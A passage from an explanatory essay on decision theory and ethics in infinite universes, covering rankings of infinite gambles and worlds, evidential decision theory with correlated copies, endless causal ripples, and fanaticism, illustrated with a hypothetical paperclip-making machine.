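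Meacham's remedy is to ignore the states, sort each gamble's outcomes from worst to best, and compare the worst 1% of one with the worst 1% of the other, then the next 1%, and so on. The Altadena game is ahead by 1 at every point, whether there is one coin or two. This method always agrees with *stochastic dominance*, the principle that one gamble is better than another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of utility and a better chance of reaching some level.

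Neither sorting nor dominance settles whether to play the Pasadena game or do nothing, because the difference between them is the game's payoffs, whose expected gains and expected losses are both infinite. Under Easwaran's rule of averaging over many plays, known as *weak expectation*, the game is worth ln 2, or about 0.69, so playing is better. Easwaran later proposed leaving out all payoffs above a certain size and then raising the limit. With a limit of 2.5, only the payoffs 2 and −2 remain, and the game is worth 0.5. With a limit of 5 it is worth about 0.58, and the value approaches ln 2 as the limit rises. Meacham adds this method to the sorting rule, but reports that Easwaran remains agnostic about it for lack of a principled argument.

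Oddly, dominance can rank a gamble above the same gamble with a fair bet added. Suppose someone who has played the St Petersburg game may stake the prize on a fair coin, for double or nothing. The plain game gives a ½ chance of 2, a ¼ chance of 4, a ⅛ chance of 8 and so on. With the extra toss, the player has a ½ chance of 0, a ¼ chance of 4, a ⅛ chance of 8 and so on. The gambles differ only in that the ½ chance of 2 has become a ½ chance of 0, so the plain game dominates, even though the extra bet is fair for every prize the player might win. Several philosophers have given up dominance because of such cases. Meacham keeps it and concludes that the principle that fair bets on any prize are acceptable holds only in finite cases.

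| Comparison | Relative expectation | Stochastic dominance | Easwaran's limit | Meacham's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrograd and St Petersburg, same coin | Petrograd | Petrograd | both infinite | Petrograd, by 1 |
| Altadena and Pasadena, separate coins | no ranking | Altadena | Altadena | Altadena, by 1 |
| Pasadena and nothing | no ranking | no ranking | Pasadena | Pasadena, by ln 2 |
| St Petersburg, without and with double or nothing | no ranking | without | both infinite | without, by 1 |

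### Gambles over infinite worlds

The paperclip machine has to combine the two repairs because it is unsure which of many infinite worlds it is in. Tarsney and Wilkinson extend Sum of Differences to this case. They multiply each possible level of value at each location by the change in its probability, then add up the results. If starting the press gives the machine a 90% chance of making 100 paperclips, the sum is 90. The machine may also assign a one-in-a-billion probability to the rest of the universe holding infinitely many paperclips, but that probability is the same whether or not it starts the press, so it adds nothing to the sum. This removes the step in Bostrom's argument by which a tiny probability of an infinite world paralyzes every choice.

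The comparison depends on probabilities, so the machine may also ignore distant events that it affects unpredictably. Starting the press might determine which of two storms occurs in a thousand years. If each storm is equally likely whatever the machine does, the storms cancel out when it compares its options.

Tarsney and Wilkinson report a proof that two attractive principles conflict when the gains and losses are both infinite. One is that a gamble is better if it raises the expected value at every location. The other is that a gamble is better if it replaces every outcome with a better one. The conflict appears in an example with an endless line of people. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, on toss n. Person n then gains (2n − 1) × 2ⁿ, and person n + 1 loses 2n × 2ⁿ.

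- If heads comes on toss 1, person 1 gains 2 and person 2 loses 4.
- If it comes on toss 2, person 2 gains 12 and person 3 loses 16.
- If it comes on toss 3, person 3 gains 40 and person 4 loses 48.

In every outcome, the losses exceed the gains by 2ⁿ. But person 3, for example, has a ⅛ chance of gaining 40 and a ¼ chance of losing 16, so their expected gain is 5 − 4 = 1. Everyone else in the line also has an expected gain of 1. So every person has reason to want the gamble, even though it is certain to make the world worse. The rule Tarsney and Wilkinson propose gives no ranking here, so it remains compatible with either principle.

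### What no ranking can achieve

The Pareto principle conflicts with the view that rearranging utilities among people never matters. Suppose that people's utilities are …, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, …, with one person at each whole number, and that everyone then gains one unit. Pareto ranks the new world higher because everyone is better off. But there is still exactly one person at each whole number, so the other view implies that the two worlds are equally good.

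Most proposals respond by keeping Pareto and weakening impartiality to *finite anonymity*, on which swapping utilities among finitely many people makes no difference. Overtaking satisfies both conditions but leaves some pairs unranked. William Zame and Luc Lauwers proved that the same is true of any explicit rule that satisfies both. A complete ranking that does so exists, but it is *non-constructive*, meaning that no explicit formula defines it. Fixing one particular ultrafilter would give such a ranking. Tarsney and Wilkinson object that the ranking would consist of infinitely many brute facts about which world is better. A more practical objection for a designer is that no program could carry it out.

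*A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (Dubey and Laguzzi, October 2026) considers a Pareto principle of intermediate strength. *Almost weak Pareto* ranks one stream above another when no period is worse and all but finitely many are strictly better. The paper proves that whether this principle and finite anonymity can be satisfied constructively by a complete ranking depends on which utilities a single period can have. If the possible levels include a set ordered like the whole numbers, endless both upwards and downwards, every complete ranking that satisfies both principles is non-constructive. Otherwise, an explicit function that satisfies both gives each stream a number. Such a function therefore exists for a machine that counts paperclips per day, with levels 0, 1, 2 and so on, but not for one that counts paperclips minus staples, because its levels also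 run down forever.

The explicit function would still rank some streams equally even when one has more paperclips. It counts the periods at the lowest level, and fewer is better. If two streams have equally many, it counts the periods at the next level up, and so on until it reaches a level that occurs infinitely often, where it stops. Suppose the paperclip machine can turn 2, 2, 2, … into 12, 2, 2, … by making ten extra paperclips on the first day. Both streams have no days below 2 and infinitely many days at 2, so they tie. Even 2, 3, 2, 3, … ties with 2, 2, 2, … for the same reason.

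Askell's result is more sweeping because it shows which worlds can't be ranked at all, rather than requiring a complete ranking and showing what goes wrong. Besides Pareto over people, it assumes that "at least as good as" is transitive, that one can permute the people in a pair of worlds without changing anything else about the pair, and that if one world is at least as good as another, the same holds for any exact duplicate of the pair. Suppose worlds 1 and 2 have infinite populations with no members in common. In world 1, 99% of the people are happy and the rest are miserable, while in world 2 only 1% are happy. Now suppose world 1 is at least as good as world 2.

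1. Make a copy of world 1, called world 3, with the people of world 2 in it. Assign their positions so that everyone who was miserable in world 2 is still miserable, and half of the people who were happy are miserable too. This is possible because there are infinitely many positions of each kind. By Pareto, world 2 is better than world 3.
2. Make a copy of world 2, called world 4, with the people of world 1 in it. Assign their positions so that everyone who was happy in world 1 is still happy, and half of the miserable people are happy too. By Pareto, world 4 is better than world 1.
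3. Worlds 3 and 4 duplicate worlds 1 and 2, so world 3 is at least as good as world 4.

World 1 is then at least as good as world 2, world 2 is better than world 3, world 3 is at least as good as world 4, and world 4 is better than world 1. This would make world 1 better than itself, which is absurd, so world 1 isn't at least as good as world 2. A parallel argument shows that world 2 isn't at least as good as world 1 either, so the two are incomparable. Askell concludes that most pairs of infinite worlds are incomparable, and regards giving up any of the four assumptions as a serious loss.

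Ord's method adds up value by place, so it ranks a world that is 99% happy on every planet infinitely far above its opposite. Most people would agree with that ranking, and it counts against Pareto over people. Pivato instead doubts that it makes sense to identify a person in one world with a person in a completely different world. Without such identities, the argument's first two steps have no meaning. An agent whose utility concerns paperclips at places can also avoid the argument, but then needs an order in which to add up the places.

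*A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) also gives a general argument against incomparability. It derives a contradiction between many forms of incomparability and two weak principles about lotteries, one of which is a version of Pareto for people's prospects. But those principles closely resemble the two that conflict in the example of the coin and the line of people, so the argument probably does not carry over to infinite worlds.

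### Finite and infinite effects

Almost none of these disputes matter for an agent whose acts change the prospects of only finitely many locations. Sum of Differences, overtaking, expanding regions and hyperreal sums all let it ignore the rest of the universe, so the paperclip machine again makes 100 paperclips. It is indifferent only if it compares averages. Tarsney and Wilkinson think our own situation is close to this, since the speed of light and the eventual heat death of the universe seem to limit what anyone can affect.

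Acts with infinite effects, for instance through distant copies of the agent or an endless chain of consequences, are sometimes easy to rank. If an act raises the chance that an infinite population of happy people will exist from 50% to 51%, the differences between acting and not acting add up to infinity in any order, so the act is better and no finite loss can outweigh it.

Suppose instead that the population contains infinitely many good lives with value 1 and infinitely many bad ones with value −1. The same act then contributes 0.01 for each good life and −0.01 for each bad one, and the sum depends on the order in which these terms are added. Or suppose the act makes it more likely that lives in an infinite future will alternate between 2 and 6 instead of between 3 and 4. Half the lives would be worse by 1 and half would be better by 2. Overtaking favours the change if the lives have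 a fixed order, but Sum of Differences gives no ranking.

A small probability of such an effect is enough to cause the problem. If making 100 paperclips changes the chance of the mixed population by one in a trillion, the sum still contains infinitely many gains and infinitely many losses, so the machine can't compare making 100 with making none. It can compare them only if that chance is exactly the same either way. Tarsney and Wilkinson suggest that this may be true of choosing breakfast, but probably not of choices that affect whether humanity survives the century.

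## Infinite influence through copies and endless causal chains

Rules that compare options by their differences work well when an act changes only finitely many places. But two arguments imply that in an infinite universe, almost every act influences infinitely many places. One relies on distant copies of the agent who face the same choice, and the other on physical effects that never stop spreading.

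### Copies that face the same choice

Suppose someone can give $5,000 to a charity that will save a life, or spend it on a family holiday. In an infinite universe, infinitely many people very like this person face almost exactly the same choice. They are too far apart to influence each other, but they think alike, so if one donates, the others probably do too.

A causal decision theorist weighs only what an act causes, and so compares one life with one holiday, while an evidential decision theorist weighs what the act is evidence for, and so compares infinitely many lives with infinitely many holidays.

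Having infinitely many copies doesn't help an agent choose if it compares totals. *The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a case called Moral Newcomb. Box A holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B holds ten doses if a reliable predictor foresaw that the agent would take only box B, and is otherwise empty. The agent may take only box B or both boxes. If all the copies take only box B, each saves ten people, and if they all take both, each saves one. The number of people saved is infinite either way, so the totals tie. Comparing the outcomes place by place breaks the tie, because taking only box B saves nine more people wherever there is a copy. These differences are all positive, so they add up to infinity in any order.

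The donation is harder to rank because the people whose lives it saves gain while the donors' families lose. There are infinitely many gains and infinitely many losses, so their sum depends on the order in which they are added. One solution is to pair each holiday with the life it would pay for. If a life counts as 1,000 and a holiday as 1, each pair has a net gain of 999. A rule that adds up value inside a growing region does this pairing almost automatically if donors and recipients live on the same planet. The region's edge separates some pairs, but their share becomes negligible because volume grows faster than surface area.

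There may also be *anti-correlated* agents, who tend to do the opposite of what the agent does. If a region contains 200 correlated agents and 100 anti-correlated ones, all facing Moral Newcomb, taking one box is evidence for a net gain of 200 × 9 − 100 × 9 = 900 lives. But if both groups are infinite, the same people could be rearranged so that each region has twice as many anti-correlated agents as correlated ones. Taking one box would then be evidence for a loss of 900 lives in a region of the same size. The rearrangement reverses the ranking of the two choices without changing how well off anyone is. The growing-region rule therefore conflicts with the Pareto principle for people, which implies that two worlds are equally good if everyone is equally well off in both.

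MacAskill and colleagues accept that their argument depends on which rule is right. They conclude that anyone who wants to avoid widespread incomparability between infinite worlds will probably hold a view that favours taking one box. They also think that an agent should expect more correlated agents than anti-correlated ones unless it has reason to think it is unusual.

### Fixed proportions as evidence

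According to Knutzen's Every History argument, physical laws determine what proportion of an agent's copies help someone in need, and no single choice changes that proportion. Whether this contradicts evidential decision theory, as it seems to, depends on what the agent knows.

Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that two-thirds of its copies donate and that one-third do. Donating is twice as probable on the first hypothesis, so an agent that donates should raise its probability for that hypothesis from 1/2 to 2/3. It then expects the proportion of donors to be

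2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9.

If the agent refuses, it expects 4/9. Its choice is evidence of what the proportion is but doesn't change it, much as a fever is evidence of an infection it didn't cause.

If the agent knows that exactly two-thirds of its copies donate, its choice gives it no evidence about the others. It learns only which group it belongs to, so the choice is self-locating in Knutzen's sense. An evidential theorist with this knowledge counts only their own donation, just as a causal theorist does. An agent can therefore believe both that physical laws fix the proportion and that its own choice is evidence about infinitely many others, as long as it doesn't know the proportion. Realistically, it won't know, because nobody can calculate from physics how many people like them give to charity.

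Correlation can also make an average sensitive to the agent's choice. The paperclip machine can't change the average number of paperclips per galaxy in an infinite universe through its causal effects alone. But suppose one galaxy in a billion contains a machine like it, and they all choose alike. Making 100 paperclips instead of none is then evidence that the average is higher by 0.0000001, which is enough to rank the options. Correlation doesn't help a machine that wants only that every possible design of paperclip exist somewhere, if the machine is sure that every history occurs.

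### Ripples without end

Schwitzgebel and Barandes (2024) argue in *The Weirdness of the World* that ordinary cause and effect also gives people infinite influence. Their example is someone raising a hand.

1. The hand deflects photons and air molecules, and some of the deflected particles escape into space.
2. An escaping particle eventually hits something, such as a dust grain or a star, and changes it slightly. That object then sends out particles on different paths, which change other objects in turn.
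3. Time continues forever after *heat death*, the state in which the stars have burned out and matter is thin and nearly uniform. Particles still come together by chance now and then, and very rarely they form a whole galaxy.
4. The ripple reaches infinitely many of these galaxies. Any kind of effect that has a fixed chance of happening at each encounter, however small, will almost certainly happen eventually.

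In one such galaxy, a particle from the ripple triggers an alert at a radio telescope. A scientist stops to look at it, doesn't send the email she was writing, and so misses the hike on which she would have died. Elsewhere the same ripple kills another scientist. It also causes infinitely many people who closely resemble the person who raised a hand to raise their own. Schwitzgebel and Barandes call them puppets, but the original person has little control over them, because raising the other hand afterwards sends out a different ripple, which may never reach the same people.

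Some ripples may die out, for instance if a particle decays without affecting anything. Schwitzgebel and Barandes answer that the ripple branches. If each interaction produces *n* new particles, there are *n*ᵐ of them after *m* interactions, minus those that stopped. This answer works only if more than one branch survives each interaction on average. Suppose every affected object sends out two particles, and each particle has an independent 10% chance of having no effect. A ripple that starts with one object then has about a 98.8% chance of continuing forever, and a ripple that starts with many objects is almost certain to. If the chance of having no effect is 60%, only 0.8 branches survive each interaction on average, and every ripple eventually dies out.

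The last step also works only if the chance of an effect doesn't shrink too fast from one encounter to the next. If the chance is 1/4 at the first encounter, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on, there is a 50% chance that the effect never happens, even in infinite time. Schwitzgebel and Barandes assume that galaxies keep appearing at a rate that doesn't decline.

### The objection from heat death

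Knutzen finds it hard to believe that our actions could have infinite effects if the universe is heading for heat death. Schwitzgebel and Barandes reply that heat death doesn't end the motion of particles, and that endless random fluctuations are the most straightforward consequence of standard physics. They acknowledge that this is speculative, and that on some theories the universe would settle into a stationary state without fluctuations.

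Small fluctuations are far more common than large ones, so a universe that produces galaxies by chance would produce vastly more *Boltzmann brains* than galaxies. These are lone observers that form by chance and soon disappear. Some would have exactly the memories and experiences of a physicist on Earth. Carroll (2017), in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, argues that theories on which most observers are Boltzmann brains are unacceptable, because anyone who believed such a theory would have to suspect that their evidence for it was a chance illusion.

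Schwitzgebel notes that the problem disappears if some other process, such as new bursts of cosmic inflation, creates ordinary observers fast enough to outnumber the Boltzmann brains. But the ripple argument also requires that an act's effects reach the new galaxies. In what Schwitzgebel calls the *Erasure Cosmology*, the universe collapses and a new Big Bang follows, which unfolds in exactly the same way whatever anyone did before, so each act has only finite effects even though the future is infinite.

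### Infinite good and infinite harm

If the ripple argument is right, donating to charity and burning down a neighbour's house both have infinitely many good effects and infinitely many bad ones. Each total is ∞ − ∞, plus a finite local effect. The two acts help and harm different people, so the infinite parts don't cancel when the acts are compared, as a background that neither act affected would.

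The comparison may never settle even if it uses running scores instead of totals. Suppose each act's distant effects are like tosses of its own fair coin, with heads adding 1 and tails adding nothing. After a million tosses each, the two scores typically differ by about 700, and the gap keeps growing on average. The lead also changes infinitely often, so neither act stays ahead for good, whatever advantage the donation had at the start. Schwitzgebel reports that a rule from philosopher Hayden Wilkinson gives no better guidance in a similar case, because under it the difference goes to plus or minus infinity with equal probability.

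A reader of *How Not to Calculate Utilities in an Infinite Universe* suggests that an act's share in causing later events shrinks with time, perhaps as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, which has a finite sum. Schwitzgebel replies that this might work for the average effect, or for the ratio of good effects to bad ones, but not for the sum. However, if each effect counted only in proportion to the act's share in causing it, and no effect was larger than some fixed size, the sum would be finite too. A better reply is that we should count the difference an act makes, not its share among the causes. If the scientist would have died without the ripple, the act makes a difference of one whole life, however many other causes contributed.

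Tarsney and Wilkinson's rule of comparing probabilities is a more promising repair, since it leaves out every future person whose prospects are the same whether the agent donates or commits arson. But very small differences in people's prospects could still have an infinite sum or no definite sum. The sum stays finite if the differences shrink quickly enough. For example, if an expected difference of *d* halves at every encounter, the total is 2*d*. Chaotic systems often lose information about their starting point this fast, but the repair works only if this continues throughout an infinite future.

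*Chaos, add infinitum* argues that existing solutions to the problems of chaos and infinite value don't work well together. Infinite worlds that differ through chaotic effects are incomparable even under the standard fixes, and the paper's own solution has some peculiar implications.

### The evidentialist's wager

Many philosophers are unsure whether causal or evidential decision theory is correct. MacAskill and colleagues argue that an altruistic agent should usually follow evidential theory, even if it thinks causal theory is much more likely to be correct, because more is at stake in the choice if evidential theory is correct.

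In Moral Newcomb, suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time and there are no copies. Under evidential decision theory, taking only box B is worth 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 lives and taking both is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 11 = 1.1, a difference of 8.8. Under causal decision theory, taking both is worth one life more than taking only box B. An agent that gives evidential theory a 1% chance of being right and causal theory a 99% chance compares an expected gain of 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 lives from taking only box B with 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 lives from taking both, so it takes both.

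Correlated agents multiply the evidential stakes and leave the causal stakes unchanged. The evidential stakes must grow by a factor of more than 11.25 to reverse the decision, and twelve perfectly correlated agents, including the one deciding, are enough for that. If the agent's choice raises the probability that each of the others takes one box by one percentage point, about 1,025 others are enough. MacAskill and colleagues cite an estimate by Bostrom that Earth alone could sustain 10¹⁶ future lives.

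In an infinite universe, any positive credence in evidential decision theory, however small, is enough for that theory to determine an agent's choice. With a credence of one in a billion, this takes about 114 million perfectly correlated copies of the agent, and a large enough region contains that many.

The wager requires a common scale for the two theories. MacAskill and colleagues argue that one is easy to find because both theories evaluate outcomes the same way and disagree only about probabilities. To show that this scale doesn't predetermine the result, they imagine an agent with an evil twin who always makes the same choice and whose donations cancel half the good the agent does. The twin reduces the evidential stakes from $9,600 to $4,800, while the causal stakes stay at $10,000.

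It is harder to say whether an agent should hedge between theories of rational choice at all. Hedging requires a theory about how to act when unsure which theory is right, and the agent may be unsure of that theory too, and so on without end. MacAskill and colleagues call this a major challenge and assume for the sake of argument that it has a solution.

The ripple argument is also a problem for the wager, which assumes that the causal stakes are finite. If every act has infinite effects, the causal stakes are finite only if those effects cancel out in expectation. The wager can also make acts incomparable overall, because any weighted average that includes an undefined evidential value is itself undefined.

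### How such an agent would behave

For an agent that compares differences, correlation with its copies often raises the stakes without changing the choice. If making 100 paperclips is the best option for one machine, it is also the best option for copies in the same position. A machine behaves differently when its situation is unusual. Suppose one factory in a thousand has a scrap heap that a machine could turn into 100 paperclips, while every factory has a wire leak whose repair would save 10. If a machine with a scrap heap has time for only one job and counts only the effects it causes, it should use the scrap.

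Now suppose that repairing its own leak raises the probability that each machine without a scrap heap repairs its leak by 5 percentage points. For every thousand factories, the repair is evidence for 10 + 999 × 0.05 × 10, or about 510 paperclips, compared with 100 from the scrap. An evidential machine that adds up value in growing regions therefore repairs the leak, choosing an action that machines in many other factories would also take over a larger gain that few of them could make.

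Correlation may also change an agent's attitude to risk. Wilkinson (2022) argues in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?* that evidential decision theory makes agents risk-neutral in moral decisions, given plausible assumptions about the world. Suppose a cautious agent prefers saving one life for certain to a 50% chance of saving three. If a million copies choose as the agent does, and their gambles have independent outcomes, gambling will save about 1.5 million people, give or take a few thousand, while the safe option will save one million. Choosing the gamble is then evidence of an almost certain gain.

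Some evidential theorists go further and hold that an agent should compromise with distant agents who have different values but decide in similar ways. If a machine that values paperclips spares some wire for staples, this may be evidence that staple-makers elsewhere spare some for paperclips. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, doubts that this should guide humans or early AI systems. DiGiovanni suggests that agents may be much more strongly correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. In that case, the paperclip machine's choice would be evidence mainly about other paperclip machines, giving it little reason to spare any wire.

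## Fanaticism and the small chance of making a difference

An agent that is 99.9% sure its actions make no difference chooses them based entirely on the 0.1% chance that they do, like the machine with the probably disconnected press. This is harmless as long as that 0.1% consists of ordinary possibilities, such as a working press. But the same arithmetic can lead to fanaticism, where a one-in-a-trillion chance of an enormous payoff decides what the agent does.

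### Setting aside the view that nothing matters

Ross (2006) uses this arithmetic in *Rejecting ethical deflationism* to set aside moral theories on which no choice matters. Suppose someone is 99.9% sure that all acts are equally worth doing, and puts the remaining 0.1% of their credence in an ordinary theory on which saving lives is good. The first theory gives them no reason to prefer one act to another, so they should save lives, as if they were certain of the second.

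Ross weighs each theory by its probability and its *disparity*, which is the value of the best option minus the average value of the others. The same calculation works for the machine's two hypotheses about its press. If the press works, the best option is worth 100 paperclips and the other two average 5, so the disparity is 95. If the press is disconnected, the disparity is 0. Multiplying each disparity by the probability of its hypothesis gives 0.095 and 0. The first number stays larger than the second unless the machine becomes certain that the press is disconnected.

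The argument shows that someone who suspects that nothing matters can ignore that suspicion when making decisions, but it gives no reason to think the suspicion is false.

### When acts have no value at all

Ross also wants to set aside nihilism, which he defines as the different view that acts have no value at all, so that no act is better than another and no two acts are equally good. MacAskill (2014), in *Normative Uncertainty*, points out that even a one-in-a-billion chance that nihilism is true leaves every act without an expected value, as a tiny chance of a Pasadena game does. MacAskill, who first published the argument in *The Infectiousness of Nihilism* (2013), finds this "pretty terrifying", since intelligent philosophers defend nihilism and it would be rash to rule it out completely.

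Ross tries to avoid the problem by not calculating expected values. He imagines a person who can send a runaway trolley left or right. Left is better according to one theory, and nihilism provides no reason to go right, so the reason to go left is unopposed. The general principle is to choose A over B if some theories favour A and none favours B.

MacAskill shows that Ross's principle can give circular recommendations. In one of his examples, a world government chooses between three policies, A, B and C, and divides its confidence between three moral theories. Each theory can compare only two of the policies. The first ranks A above B, the second ranks B above C, and the third ranks C above A. No theory opposes any of these rankings, so the principle recommends A over B, B over C and C over A.

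The principle also lets an unlikely theory overrule a likely one. Suppose a person is 99% sure of a theory on which C is far better than A, but neither can be compared with B. The other 1% of their confidence goes to a theory that ranks A slightly above B and B slightly above C. By Ross's principle, A beats B and B beats C, because only the unlikely theory ranks those pairs. The person then can't also prefer C to A without having cyclic preferences, even though nearly all their confidence and nearly all the stakes favour C over A.

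It is a mistake to treat a missing comparison as a tie. MacAskill illustrates the difference with two lives. Abraham lives for four periods, with well-being of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Bethenel is born one period later and lives for five, with well-being of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Abraham is better off whenever both are alive, but Bethenel has the better life overall. Comparing them only when both are alive leaves out the periods when only one of them exists.

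Filling in the missing values in every possible way and looking for an act that comes out best each time also fails, because there may be no such act. Suppose someone is 99% sure of utilitarianism and 1% sure of nihilism, and can save a billion happy people or let them die. One way of filling in nihilism's missing values makes letting them die better by the value of a trillion lives. One per cent of a trillion is ten billion, which outweighs the billion lives at stake under utilitarianism.

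In MacAskill's own solution, the person first asks what it would be rational to do if each theory were true, and only then weighs the answers by their probabilities. If nihilism were true, any choice would be permissible. So the person is 99% sure that they should save the billion people and 1% sure that either choice is fine, which means they should save them. Nihilism then never affects a decision, as Ross wanted. The drawback is that a person choosing between two options at a time may pick A over B, B over C, and C over A, which MacAskill is willing to accept.

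*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) offers a different remedy for theories that can compare hardly anything. It fills in the missing values, but then rescales the results so that they are as spread out as the values under the person's other theories. This prevents a theory with a 0.01% chance of being true from gaining influence just because someone happened to fill in enormous values.

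Whether a suspicion of powerlessness is harmless therefore depends on whether the agent's acts would be equal in value or have no defined value:

| What the agent is 99.9% sure of | Value of its acts if it is right | Effect of the other 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Its press is disconnected | equal and finite | decides every choice |
| Nothing it does changes the average number of paperclips per galaxy | equal and finite | decides every choice |
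| There are infinitely many paperclips elsewhere | equal and infinite | none, unless it compares differences |
| There are infinitely many paperclips and infinitely many staples elsewhere | undefined | none, unless it compares differences |
| Nihilism is true | none | none, unless it has a rule for missing values |

Comparing differences solves the problem for the third and fourth agents because the distant paperclips and staples are the same whatever they do, and so cancel out. It doesn't help the fifth agent, because a nihilist has no values to subtract. The paperclip machine never faces the fifth agent's problem in its pure form because, even if it is unsure about the facts, its utility function gives every finite collection of paperclips a value.

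### Small credences with high stakes

Because Ross's method weights theories by their disparity as well as their credence, it gives no weight to a theory with no disparity and enormous weight to an unlikely theory with an enormous disparity. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord illustrate this with Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie. Doug is 99% sure of utilitarianism, according to which lying is better by 9.99 units. He gives the other 1% to an absolutist theory, according to which lying is infinitely wrong. The expected value of lying is then minus infinity, and would be even if his credence in absolutism were one in a trillion.

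Ross considered accepting such conclusions, but also suggested that a reasonable person would give fanatical theories at most an infinitesimal credence. *Moral Uncertainty* rejects both answers. Kant and others seem to have held absolutist views, so near-total confidence that they were wrong looks excessive. Accepting the conclusion doesn't help, because Doug should also give some credence to a theory on which failing to save the ten people is infinitely wrong. Almost any act is infinitely right on some conceivable theory and infinitely wrong on another, so its expected value is undefined.

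Doug has a partial way out, because it isn't obvious how to put the two theories on one scale. If the scale makes them agree about the value of a life, lying is infinitely bad under absolutism. If it makes them agree about how bad a lie is, saving lives is almost worthless under absolutism, but under utilitarianism saving the ten lives matters far more than avoiding one lie. Doug can divide his confidence between the two scales. With the book's numbers, he should lie if his credence in utilitarianism on the second scale is at least a ninety-ninth of his credence in absolutism. He couldn't divide his confidence this way if he were uncertain about facts, because everything would already be on one scale.

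### How a tie-breaker produces a fanatic

When every act has some chance of an infinite payoff, a sensible person would break the tie by comparing the chances. In *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, Hájek and Jackson think one should clearly prefer a 90% chance of an infinite payoff to a 10% chance. Schlesinger's rule, which is to choose the act that makes the infinite payoff most probable, gives this answer.

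Schlesinger's tie-breaker can make the paperclip machine sacrifice its ordinary output for a tiny increase in the chance of an infinite payoff. Suppose the machine's ordinary work produces 100 paperclips and has a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of revealing a way to make infinitely many. The machine could instead melt down its entire stock to build a device that has a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing infinitely many paperclips and will otherwise produce none. Both options have infinite expected utility, so without a tie-breaker the machine is indifferent. With Schlesinger's, it melts down the stock, because the device is a thousand times more likely to lead to infinitely many paperclips. It would do the same if ordinary work produced a billion times as many paperclips, since finite numbers of paperclips count only when two options have exactly the same chance of an infinite payoff.

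This also happens if the machine believes that the universe may already contain infinitely many paperclips. If it assigns this a 50% probability, the chance of an infinite total is 50% plus half of one in a trillion if it builds the device, and 50% plus half of one in a quadrillion if it doesn't. Building the device gives the slightly higher chance, so the rule that prevents infinitarian paralysis makes the machine put all its resources into a project that will almost certainly fail.

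An agent can prefer the device without Schlesinger's rule. In Ord's hyperreal arithmetic, a trillionth of an infinite number is still larger than any finite number, so the machine builds the device without a separate tie-breaker. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, reach the same result without assuming expected utility. Suppose an agent prefers any chance of an infinite payoff to any finite amount, and the device has a higher chance of the infinite payoff than ordinary work does. Suppose also that the device gives the infinite payoff whenever ordinary work would have. In those cases the two are equally good. In all other cases, ordinary work gives something finite and the device still has some chance of giving infinitely much, so the agent prefers the device. Because the device is never worse and sometimes better, the agent prefers it overall.

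Such an agent may keep trying even when it is almost certain to fail. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that our descendants have reached the limits of technology and are almost certain that nobody can produce infinite value. They can spend their resources on an excellent finite utopia or on further research into infinite value. If any chance of infinite value outweighs any finite value, they choose the research. Each failure makes them more confident that the research is hopeless, but never completely certain, so they continue.

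In the meantime, their behaviour might look normal. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that the best way for people today to pursue infinite value may be to help civilization survive and flourish, which is worth doing anyway. A fanatical paperclip machine might likewise spend years making itself safer and better informed, as a machine with modest goals would. Its reasons would be different, though, and the two machines would act differently once the long shot became available. The fanatical machine may also have no idea which of its acts raises the chance of an infinite payoff. It then faces a kind of paralysis again, because it can't estimate the only thing that matters to it.

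### The devil's trades

Banning infinite payoffs doesn't prevent fanaticism. In a story by Beckstead and Thomas, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, which seems an excellent trade. He then offers a hundred years with a probability of 0.999², and keeps multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. The person accepts 50,000 trades and dies that night, holding a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that had less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

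With slightly larger steps, the paperclip machine needs fewer trades to reach a near-zero chance of getting any paperclips. Suppose it starts with a guaranteed 100 paperclips, and each trade multiplies the number of paperclips by ten and the probability of getting them by 0.99. Each trade then multiplies the expected number by 9.9, so the machine accepts. Its chance of getting any paperclips is 37% after 100 trades, 0.7% after 500, and about 2 in a billion after 2,000.

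Each trade looks good, yet the last ticket looks much worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory of such gambles must accept one of three things:

- **Recklessness**: for any certain payoff, however good, and any probability above zero, however small, some finite payoff is so large that the small chance of it is better. This is what other authors call fanaticism.
- **Timidity**: in some cases, no increase in a payoff, however large, makes up for a slight decrease in its probability.
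- **Intransitivity**: A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

The proof uses the devil's method. If timidity is false, then for any gamble there is a better one with a slightly lower probability of a larger payoff. Starting from certainty, a finite number of these slight decreases can reach any probability above zero. If "better than" is transitive, the last gamble is better than the first, so recklessness follows.

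Beckstead and Thomas mostly leave the discussion of intransitivity to others. Intransitive preferences are a practical problem because an agent that prefers each ticket to the one before it, but prefers the first to the last, would pay to return to the first ticket and then accept the same trades again.

Ordinary caution about risk doesn't by itself prevent recklessness. In Lara Buchak's theory of risk, a cautious agent shrinks the probability of a good outcome before multiplying it by the outcome's utility. If the agent squares the probability, for example, a one-in-a-million chance counts as one in a trillion. But a payoff with a million times more utility makes up for that. As long as utility has no upper limit, the cautious agent will still take reckless gambles, though it needs a larger payoff to do so.

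### What timidity costs

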